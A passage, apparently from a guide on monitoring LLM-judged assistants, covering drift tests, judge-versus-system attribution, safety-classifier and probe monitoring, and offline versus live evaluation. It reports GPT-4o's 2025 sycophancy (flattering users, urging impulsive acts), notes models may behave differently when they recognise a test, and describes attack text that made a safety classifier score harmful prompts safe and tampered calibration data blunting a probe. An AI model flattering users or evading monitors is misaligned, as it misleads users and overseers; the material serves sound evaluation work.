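Sometimes the shop needs a decision instead of an estimate. Suppose its managers will keep the assistant running only if they are confident that fewer than 2% of conversations are defective. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statistical test. The test assumes that at least 2% of conversations are defective, and passes the assistant only if results this favourable would then be unlikely, usually with a probability of 5% or less.

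The first step converts the limit L on defects into a limit on flags:

f<sub>L</sub> = (1 − Sp) + J × L.

For the shop this is 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.02, or 4.54%. The observed flagged rate has to be far enough below this figure to rule out chance. The threshold is

f<sub>L</sub> − 1.645 × √[f<sub>L</sub>(1 − f<sub>L</sub>)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m<sub>d</sub> + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m<sub>a</sub>].

The last two terms in the square root cover uncertainty about the evaluator. If the shop knew the error rates exactly, both terms would disappear. With 100,000 verdicts, the threshold would then be 4.43%, and the flagged rate of 3.77% would pass easily. If the shop has estimated the error rates from 100 defective and 1,000 acceptable conversations, the threshold falls to 3.65% and the assistant fails. With 2,000 acceptable conversations, the threshold rises to 3.90% and the assistant passes. More verdicts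 would hardly change the result, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

The shop may reach a decision sooner with human labels alone. If it read 1,100 random conversations and found 11 defects, it could pass the assistant without using the evaluator. At a true rate of 2%, a sample that size would have less than a 1% chance of containing 11 or fewer defects. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good system, and the shop's evaluator falls well short of it.

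In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the judge-based test clearly beat human labels alone only when the judge was accurate. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the systems that deserved to pass. However, Feng and colleagues' test has the advantage of showing which of the judge's error rates is limiting the result, so a team knows what to improve or measure better.

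The 5% limit on false passes is approximate. Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, as in the shop's case. Using the same labels to choose the best of several judges and to run the test also raises the chance of a false pass, so they recommend choosing the judge on a separate set.

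## Detecting change and telling whether the system or the evaluator changed

Suppose the shop's evaluator flagged 3.77% of conversations in November and flags 4.76% in December. As the last section showed, a fall in specificity from 0.97 to 0.96 would be enough to cause this rise. Other explanations are possible, and they fall into four groups:

- Customers make different requests. Suppose the evaluator flags 3.5% of ordinary conversations and 8% of conversations about gift returns. If gift returns grow from 6% to 28% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 3.77% to 4.76%, although the rate for each kind of conversation is the same as before.
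- The system changes. A developer edits the assistant's prompt, a provider updates its model, or someone deletes a page from the returns policy.
- The judge changes. Its provider updates the model, or a colleague rewords the rubric.
- The shop's standards change. Managers decide that brusque replies are defects, or shorten the returns period from 30 days to 14.

The shop may undo a good update if it blames the assistant when the judge has become stricter, and customers will keep receiving false promises if it blames the judge for a real fault in the assistant.

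The easiest check is to compare flag rates within each type of request, which removes the effect of changes in the mix of requests. It can't show whether gift returns have become harder for the assistant to handle or harder for the judge to assess.

In the literature, "judge drift" refers to two problems that need different tests. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the term for a judge that starts scoring the same cases differently. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to a judge that stays the same but agrees less with people because the cases have changed.

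### How noise and constant faults hide a change

Some measurements vary so much from run to run that a real change is hard to detect. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* describes 220 runs of an agent that checks bundles of audit documents. One group of monitors, which compared each run with the others, averaged 0.44 findings per run with a standard deviation of 0.55. The operator would need about 390 runs before a change and 390 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in that average. Another monitor averaged 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, so 16 runs before and 16 after would give the same chance of detecting a change of one finding per run.

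But the steadier monitor was useless for finding errors in the documents. The researchers planted one error in each of 100 bundles and compared the results with those from clean versions. They expected variation in the findings to distinguish the two, but it didn't. The agent treated every document as an invoice, so the monitor reported dozens of extraction faults whether or not the bundle contained a planted error. Extra runs would not have helped, because the defect was constant rather than random. Similarly, if the shop's assistant retrieved the wrong policy for every return, its failure rate on returns would stay near 100% after a second fault appeared. The shop would have to repair the constant fault before it could detect others.

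### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop runs it once, on a sample size chosen in advance. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each further test, and would reach 79% within 30 days if the shop ran independent daily tests. Tests run after every conversation use much of the same data, so the chance grows more slowly per test, but it keeps growing as long as testing continues.

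Limiting the test to recent data doesn't solve this. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the example of ADWIN, a drift detector that adjusts the length of its window. ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but not over the whole data stream.

Li measured false alarms from a test that compares a judge's recent scores with human labels after every new observation. The test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset. In 60 streams that did contain a change, 16 of its alarms came before the change.

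#### How an e-process works

An e-process is a running total of evidence that the shop can inspect at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. It uses the same betting argument as E-valuator, but the betting continues from one conversation to the next.

Before each observation, the software bets that something has changed, with a stake that can depend only on earlier observations. If it starts with a total of 1 and nothing has changed, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

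The guarantee depends on knowing the average score when nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) simulated a betting test on streams without a change. When the test used the true average as its reference, it raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of streams. When it used an average estimated from 500 scores, the rate was between 1.0% and 4.5%, depending on the classifier. This was still below the 5% limit, but with little margin at the upper end.

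### Li's method, step by step

In June 2026, Li published a method that uses two e-processes to separate a worse system from a changed judge.

1. A cheap judge scores every item.
2. A strong judge scores a random sample, 30% of items in the main tests.
3. The main monitor combines the two sets of scores by a form of prediction-powered inference. It keeps a separate e-process for each combination of topic and rubric item, and bets that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier level on a scale from 0 to 1.
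4. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set, 200 items with fixed human labels. After every fifth live item, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
5. A second group of e-processes bets that the gap between the judge and the human labels has changed.
6. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and gives a verdict.

The separate e-processes in step 3 matter because a fault may affect only one topic. When Li pooled all the topics, the monitor never detected a mild fault in creative writing, even with 30% of items sampled.

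The anchors are 200 stored answers with human labels, so changes in the live assistant can't affect them. If the judge's scores on them shift by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

#### The anchor calculation

For each anchor, Li rescales the difference between the judge's score and the human score:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2.

A value of 0.5 means that they agree, and a lower value means that the judge was stricter. Let q be the average of g over all the anchors before monitoring starts. To bet that the judge has become stricter, the software multiplies the running total after each anchor by

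1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the stake. A second total, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient. Five rubric items and two directions make ten totals. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, each total has to reach 10 ÷ 0.1, or 100, before it raises an alarm.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a stricter judge marks every anchor 0.16 lower, so that g is 0.42. At λ = 2, the largest stake allowed here, the total grows by 16% with each anchor and passes 100 after 32 anchors. In practice, the gaps vary and the stake has to be learned from earlier gaps. When Li made a real judge about this much stricter on helpfulness, the median delay was 370 live items, or 74 anchors.

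Li scores every anchor once at the start, so q is an exact average rather than an estimate from a sample. This holds only if the unchanged judge would give the same scores again. If its scores vary at random, some of the error that Leong measured returns.

#### The attribution rule

A changed judge can set off both monitors, because the main monitor uses its scores too. The rule therefore allows the anchors some extra time, called a guard window. With a window of 300 items, it works like this:

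| Main monitor | Anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change detected |
| No alarm | Alarm | The judge changed |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or within the next 300 items | The judge changed |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of those 300 items | The system changed |

Waiting for 300 conversations delays a verdict against the system. The delay is about four minutes at the shop's volume, but it would be three days for a service with 100 conversations a day.

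### What the tests found

Li tested the method on assistants' answers and on summaries, using human ratings from two public datasets. Each stream had 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300, and Li repeated each test 60 times.

| Test | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ordinary test: false alarms when nothing changed | 75% | 67% |
| Anchors: false alarms when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
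| New version of the judge detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Fault in the assistant attributed to the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge. The new judge's average scores were up to 0.07 higher, and detecting the difference with the anchors took about 500 items. None of these streams led to a verdict against the system, but this is weak evidence for the attribution rule because the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could not have triggered it.

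The stricter prompt is a better test. Under it, the judge was to keep the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt, which lowered most scores enough to set off the main monitor. In half of the 120 streams, the assistant also got worse. Under the rule, "the judge changed" is still a correct verdict for those streams, and they produced 53 of the 110 correct verdicts. A team that took the verdict to mean the assistant was fine would have missed a real fault in all 53. It is safer to treat the main alarm as uninformative until the team has recalibrated the judge.

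Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, with a threshold set on 60 streams known to contain no change. It kept false alarms to 8% on assistants' answers but detected the new judge version in only 8% of streams.

The method cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every item, and 68–71% as much in the strict-prompt tests on assistants' answers with the 300-item window. At Li's prices, judging the shop's 100,000 daily conversations with the strong judge would cost $156, and this method would cost about $100 to $110. A version with less sampling and fewer anchors cost 21% as much as the strong judge, but it missed most faults in the assistant. These figures exclude the human labels for the anchors and come from short streams. Re-scoring an anchor after every fifth conversation would mean 20,000 re-scores a day at the shop, although about 100 were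 enough to detect the new judge version. The shop could sample far less often, as long as it slowed both monitors together.

### Why the anchors must react faster than the main monitor

If the judge becomes stricter, scores fall, and the main monitor can raise an alarm just as it would if the assistant had become worse. If that alarm comes more than a guard window before the anchor monitor's alarm, the rule wrongly attributes the change to the assistant.

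Li showed this by using fewer anchors and re-scoring them less often. With a simulated drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50 items, 200 anchors re-scored at every fifth item raised the alarm after about 120 items, and the rule did not attribute the change to the system in any of the 120 streams with a changed judge. With 50 anchors re-scored at every twentieth item, the alarm took about 420 items, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of the 120 streams.

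Improving the main monitor can therefore make attribution worse. With the stricter prompt and the same short window, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 7% of streams when the strong judge sampled 10% of live items, and in 33% when it sampled 30%. The team can add anchors or lengthen the guard window. Lengthening the window from 50 to 300 items cut the wrong verdicts from 29 of 120 to 10. Small changes in the judge remain the hardest to attribute because the anchors take longer to detect them.

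A change that comes after a long quiet period may also take longer to detect. The stake depends on the average of past gaps, so it could stay small after months of gaps close to normal. Restarting the e-process every month would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 10% per restart, twelve independent restarts could bring the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 72%. The shop would have to divide one yearly false-alarm allowance among the restarts.

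### What the anchors miss

The anchors reveal changes only on cases like themselves. Suppose the shop chose its anchors in June, before anyone asked about gift returns. In December the judge wrongly flags correct replies that mention the longer returns period for Christmas presents. The main monitor raises an alarm, but the judge's scores on the June anchors stay the same. Under Li's rule this counts as a change in the system, even though the assistant and the judge are both the same as before and only the requests are new. A result of "the system changed" therefore means only that live scores fell while scores on the anchors stayed the same.

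A judge update that affects only one topic can also go undetected, because Li's anchor calculation pools all topics. Splitting the anchors by topic would leave fewer in each group and require stricter alarm levels.

When standards change, the human labels on the anchors go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns period and updates the rubric but not the labels, the judge's verdicts will conflict with labels based on the old period, and the anchors will trigger an alarm about a change the shop wanted. If the shop updates neither, the rubric and labels will still match, and there will be no alarm.

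The shop therefore needs fresh human labels from current traffic as well, like those from Netflix's weekly review. Together, the checks point to different causes:

| Cause | Judge's scores on the anchors | Flagged rate within familiar request types | Judge's agreement with fresh human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Same | Usually the same | May fall on the new requests |
| Changed system | Same | Changes | Often similar, but may fall if the faults are new |
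| Changed judge | Change | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Changed standards, rubric not updated | Same | Same | Falls |

Several causes can act at once, so the table is a guide to where to look first.

### Watching scores without labels

A team without human labels can check whether the distribution of an evaluator's scores has changed. Leong tested this on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 altered ones such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks and mixed-language texts. The monitor compared the last 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set, using the largest difference between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). An alarm counted as a detection if it came after the change and a matching stream without a change raised no alarm. The monitor detected the change in 86.8% of 800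 tests, after an average of about 40 prompts with the shorter window.

The monitor mostly detected that the traffic had become more dangerous. The earlier prompts were harmless and most of the altered ones were harmful, so even a perfectly working classifier would have scored them differently. Detecting that change in requests is useful, but these results do not measure whether the classifier became less accurate.

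When a classifier did fail, the monitor could miss it. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that had caused one classifier to score them as safe. The false low scores looked just like scores for harmless prompts, and the monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 tests. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, gave most of the same prompts high scores. Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs can therefore reveal some failures that neither one's score history would show.

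Ordinary variety in prompts also causes false alarms. Leong set one monitor's threshold on a single source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a harmless mixture that included chat, code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The shop should set such thresholds on its own traffic, including traffic from busy seasons.

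#### Cut-off reasoning recorded as a score

Sometimes the scores change because the judge has stopped returning valid ones. Reasoning models generate hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and this reasoning counts towards the output token limit. Leong tested three of them, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having them rate 100 prompts for risk with a limit of 16 tokens. The reasoning used up the limit, so the replies were empty and none of the models returned a valid score. When the limit was 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts.

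Recording an empty reply as a score can make the results misleading. Leong's program recorded empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk, so the judge appeared to flag everything. A program that recorded them as the lowest risk would pass everything. On a dashboard, either error could look like a sudden change in users' behaviour.

A token limit that works on simple test prompts can still be too low for harmful ones. For o3, half the replies to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of about 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with added attack text needed about 117. At 80 tokens, nearly all the harmless prompts would get a score, compared with about 13% of the harmful ones. Current models will need different limits, but any judge that reasons at length can fail this way after an update makes its reasoning longer. The shop should record such cases as "no verdict" and send the anchors through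 the same software, with the same token limit, as live conversations.

### Probes after a model update

A probe uses the activations of the assistant's own model, so updating that model changes the system and the evaluator at once. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Fine-tuning, or further training, often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether the model was refusing or complying were fairly stable.

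Duan judged the probes mainly by AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks cases. A probe can still rank cases well after its threshold stops working. Suppose harmless prompts score between 0 and 4, harmful ones score between 3 and 8, and the threshold is 4. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts now exceed the threshold.

Shire and Kim (November 2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often a probe's false-alarm rate shifts when the underlying model is updated. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 updates to public models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in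 ten of them and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | Measure at the old threshold | Before | After | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | False alarms | 1.01% | 15.12% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Harmful prompts detected | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

At the shop, the change in the first row would cause about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. The change in the second row is harder to notice because the probe raises fewer alarms. None of the 18 probes would have counted as unreliable under Duan's AUROC criteria.

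Eight of the ten rises came from the first group of nine comparisons, nearly all of which compared a base model with the chat model made from it. Few services would make such a change while a probe was in use. Of nine later updates, most from one chat model to another, three produced a large change, up or down. The way prompts were presented to the models also differed between the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

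The repair takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection, however. For the Mistral update in the first row, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic and be safe from tampering. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

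Recalibration after a model change requires scores from the new model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that lists plausible answers to multiple-choice questions and should leave out the right one no more than 10% of the time. After a smaller model replaced the original, the system left out the right answer 9.9% of the time when calibrated on the new model's scores and 16.4% of the time when calibrated on the old model's.

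### When to recalibrate and when to rewrite the rubric

Recalibration changes how the shop uses a score, for instance by moving a threshold or re-estimating sensitivity and specificity. Recalibration is enough when the evaluator still ranks cases properly. If a new judge scores every reply 0.1 lower, lowering the pass mark by 0.1 restores the old verdicts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes testing a new judge on a fixed set of anchor cases from the service's own field before using it. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, the team can calibrate them. If the ranking of cases has changed, the team should rescore the old cases with the new judge, because no general conversion can restore the old order. If the new judge cannot tell good cases from bad ones, the team should withhold that judge's scores.

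Li's version change shows why comparing averages is not enough. The new judge's helpfulness scores were 0.064 higher on average, and their correlation with the old judge's scores was 0.88. For verbosity (whether an answer is too wordy or too brief), the rise was similar, 0.072, but the correlation was only 0.46. Subtracting a constant might be acceptable for helpfulness, but for verbosity it would correct the average and still leave many answers with scores very different from the old judge's.

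The shop has to rewrite the rubric when the judge applies the wrong rule. Suppose the returns period falls from 30 days to 14 and a rubric item reads, "The reply gives a returns period of 30 days." Changing the threshold cannot correct that item. An item worded "The returns period in the reply matches the current policy" could stay as it is, provided the judge receives the new policy. In either case, people would have to relabel the anchors that mention a returns period.

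New kinds of requests may also require a new rubric. Kleinkop and colleagues studied this with 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Software periodically revised the judge's prompt using the latest human ratings. Partway through each test, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. The table shows the average error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge in one set of tests.

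| Method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next scheduled revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Revise the instructions and choose new examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Before the change, the rewritten rubric did best, with an error 58% lower than the original prompt's, but just after the change its error was 12% higher than the original's. The rubric probably fitted the earlier conversations too closely, although the study did not test that explanation. By the end, all the methods again beat the original prompt, but most did so by less than before the change. The shop should therefore test a new rubric on older labelled conversations as well as the latest ones.

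The overall error also fell from 0.53 to 0.47 when the software rewrote the rubric as soon as the average error over the last 20 conversations reached 0.4, instead of on a fixed schedule. This required more frequent rewriting and a human rating straight after every conversation. The shop would get far fewer ratings, and later, so it would react more slowly. A window of 20 conversations would also be too short to measure the shop's 1% defect rate.

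Rewriting the rubric also changes the judge, so the shop needs a new baseline for the anchors and new estimates of sensitivity and specificity before it can correct the flagged rate again. If it runs the old and new rubrics on the same conversations for a few days, it can measure how much of the next jump on its dashboard comes from the rewrite.

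## What live monitoring and offline testing each miss

The judge that reads the shop's live conversations can also score the assistant's answers to a prepared set of questions before each release. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, notes that a team can run the same checks in both settings and investigate when the results differ. If the judge and rubric are the same, live monitoring and offline testing differ only in which conversations the judge receives and when.

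| Question | Offline test | Live monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does it cover? | Those its authors foresaw or collected | Those customers send |
| Does anyone know the correct answer? | Usually, because someone can write it in advance | Rarely |
| Can it compare two versions on equal terms? | Yes, because both versions get the same cases | Only with an A/B test, because traffic changes |
| Do rare, severe cases appear? | As often as the authors include them | Only when they happen |
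| When does it find a failure? | Before release | As it happens or afterwards |
| Who bears the cost? | The shop, in staff time and slower releases | The customer first, unless an inline check stops the reply |

If the shop has never had to recall a product, its live monitor can't show whether the assistant would tell a customer to stop using a dangerous kettle, however long it runs. The shop can check this offline by testing the assistant with an invented recall. But if customers start sending photographs of damaged parcels, which nobody thought of when writing the tests, the assistant's answers can go wrong without changing the test results.

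Rare cases are a particular problem when the harm is severe. If one conversation in 200,000 involves an electric shock from a kettle, the shop will have about 15 such conversations a month, too few to tell whether an update has raised the assistant's failure rate on them from 10% to 20%. OpenAI has the same difficulty with conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that these are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers, so OpenAI also runs offline tests on difficult cases.

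Failure rates on such tests differ from live failure rates. OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. If the shop's assistant failed 20% of its electric-shock tests, it would fail this way in about one in a million live conversations.

An offline test can also reveal a bad change before it reaches customers. When Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered questions from retrieved documents, the number of test cases it passed fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. The cases were variations on a smaller number of handwritten ones, so they contain less information than 30 independent cases, but the fall is large. Offline results can still mislead if a model recognises a test and behaves differently, which is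 one reason to replay real conversations, as described in the next section.

### Benchmark questions in 800 people's own accounts

Most benchmarks send each question to a model that has no record of earlier conversations. In a user's account, the model may also receive saved memories, personal instructions or a search history. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (September 2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo measured how much the answers differ between these two settings.

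The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each person logged in, pasted 13 prompts into separate new chats and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. For comparison, they sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, the interface that programs use to reach a model. These calls were stateless, meaning the model kept nothing from one call to the next.

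On all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more in people's own accounts than in the stateless calls. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, 93% of stateless answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of answers in people's accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. This variety is acceptable in recommendations, since different people may well like different companies, but it is more worrying on the MMLU questions, which have one right answer. On one of those questions, the answers in people's accounts included all four options, some of which never appeared in the stateless answers.

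Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of simulating a user. They put one of the following in front of each question:

- a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats
- the WildChat conversation most relevant to the question
- a short invented profile, such as a retired person with eight grandchildren

The two methods based on old conversations gave less varied answers than real accounts. The invented profiles came closest to the variety of real accounts and sometimes exceeded it. But a simulation could recommend as many different companies as real accounts do and still recommend the wrong ones, so the profiles would need adjusting to match real users.

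The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users for each method. Scores varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 percentage points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run. Nobody ran the full benchmark in real accounts, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

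The four benchmark questions can't be used to estimate that figure, because the researchers chose them because their answers already varied in stateless tests. About half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, often because they did not want to log in or found the chatbot slow. Participants asked scripted questions, so the study measured how real accounts change the answers but not what people ask.

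#### The same model in the app and through the API

A stateless test leaves out more than personal history. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. They ran every scenario with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API versions OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's behaviour.

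GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. A team therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. Hidden instructions and filters in the app may explain the gap, but users' saved memories can't, because the researchers used new accounts and temporary chats.

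The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Kirgis and colleagues retested one API version two months later and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An offline result can therefore go out of date without an announcement from the provider.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

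OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the A/B results over the testers' unease.

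OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Live monitoring found the fault within days, but only after OpenAI had fully released the model in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

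The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to please users will do well on that measure. OpenAI had live data from real users of the updated model, but no measure of how agreeable its replies had become.

OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy both offline and on live traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the offline result alone might have overstated the improvement. The live result makes that less likely, although a judge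 that overlooked some kinds of flattery could have affected both results.

### Claude's degraded replies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally put unlikely text into replies, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The third could make the software discard the most probable next word.

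Anthropic's offline tests did not reveal the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's normal practice of releasing changes to a small group of users first did not prevent these faults either. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual mix of praise and complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent.

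The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and a problem that small is easy to miss in an average. If normal replies were poor 5% of the time and misdirected ones 25% of the time, the fault would raise the overall rate only from 5% to 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, Anthropic would need about 300,000 replies from before the fault and 300,000 from after it, even if the evaluator judged every reply correctly. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests, and about 1,000 replies from each period would be enough on the same assumptions.

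Some users had a much worse experience than average because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. An affected user could get a series of bad replies while others noticed nothing. Monitoring each server group separately would make such a fault easier to find. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which would mean running known questions on the servers that customers use.

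Similar problems returned in March and April 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. At first, neither internal use nor tests reproduced the problems, and two unrelated internal differences had hidden one of the bugs from staff. Anthropic says it could make the repairs because users sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples.

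Better offline tests could have caught at least one of the three. An instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

In another case, the tests had shown in advance that reducing the model's default reasoning effort would make it slightly less capable but much faster, and Anthropic accepted the trade. Users complained, and the company reversed the change about a month later. An offline test that measures a drop in quality can't show how much users will mind it.

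### What an A/B test adds

If the shop updates its assistant on 1 December and failures rise, the cause may be the update or the Christmas traffic. An A/B test can separate the two by randomly assigning each customer to the old or the new version and running both on the same days. Christmas traffic then affects both groups about equally, so a difference too large to be chance is evidence that the new version caused it. An update to the judge also affects both groups at once. But Fiedler's experiments showed that a judge can be better at assessing one model than another, so the shop still needs human labels from both groups.

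In *Turning Fails into Features*, a talk about building agents at the automation company Zapier, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) give the example of sending 5% of traffic to a new version. At the shop, that would be 5,000 conversations a day. Suppose the new version raises the defect rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the evaluator's error rates are the same for both versions, the shop would need about 22,000 conversations with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That would take four and a half days and cause about 110 extra defects, whereas giving the new version to everyone would cause 500 a day.

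An A/B test works badly for rare harms. For example, a report of an electric shock would reach the new version about once every 40 days. The test also measures only what differs between the groups, so Netflix's test could show the effect of its explanations but not of the judge that checked them. If someone deletes a page from the shop's returns policy, both groups get equally worse answers, so the test shows no difference and only ordinary monitoring would show the decline.

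### Turning a live failure into an offline test

Suppose a person has confirmed that the assistant cancelled a customer's toaster instead of her kettle. The shop can turn that conversation into a test:

1. Save the customer's messages, her two open orders, the cancellation policy and the tool results as they were at the time.
2. Write down what counts as a pass, in this case that the kettle order is cancelled and the toaster order is still open.
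3. Run the current version on the case several times to check that the fault appears.
4. Repair the assistant and run the case again.
5. Keep the case in the set of tests that runs before every release.

After their 2025 incidents, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters.

The repeated runs are necessary because the assistant's behaviour varies. If it picks the wrong order one time in ten, a single run after a repair that fixed nothing would still pass 90% of the time, but thirty runs would all pass only about 4% of the time.

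The test must also avoid cancelling a real order. Wilinski and Balocco recommend recording tool results in the form the software uses, so a stored result can replace the real call. This works for testing a single step. In a test of the whole task, the assistant may call tools whose results were not recorded, so Zapier builds synthetic copies of the customer's environment. Such tests can take up to an hour.

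*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* describes a similar chain for a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution. Each failure has a record that includes the language, the result of any human review and whether the fault has come back. In a small pilot, answers to 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English scored an average of 23.15 out of 24. Despite this high average, the scores for five questions differed between languages by at least three points, and in one case by nine. The automatic judge also labelled some low-scoring answers as excellent, so a person should check which cases become tests.

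### Why a suite of past failures is biased

Such a suite contains only failures that somebody noticed. The shop's evaluator misses 200 defective conversations a day, and none of those can become tests unless customers complain or staff find them in a random sample. So the suite will have the fewest cases of the kinds of defect the evaluator is worst at finding.

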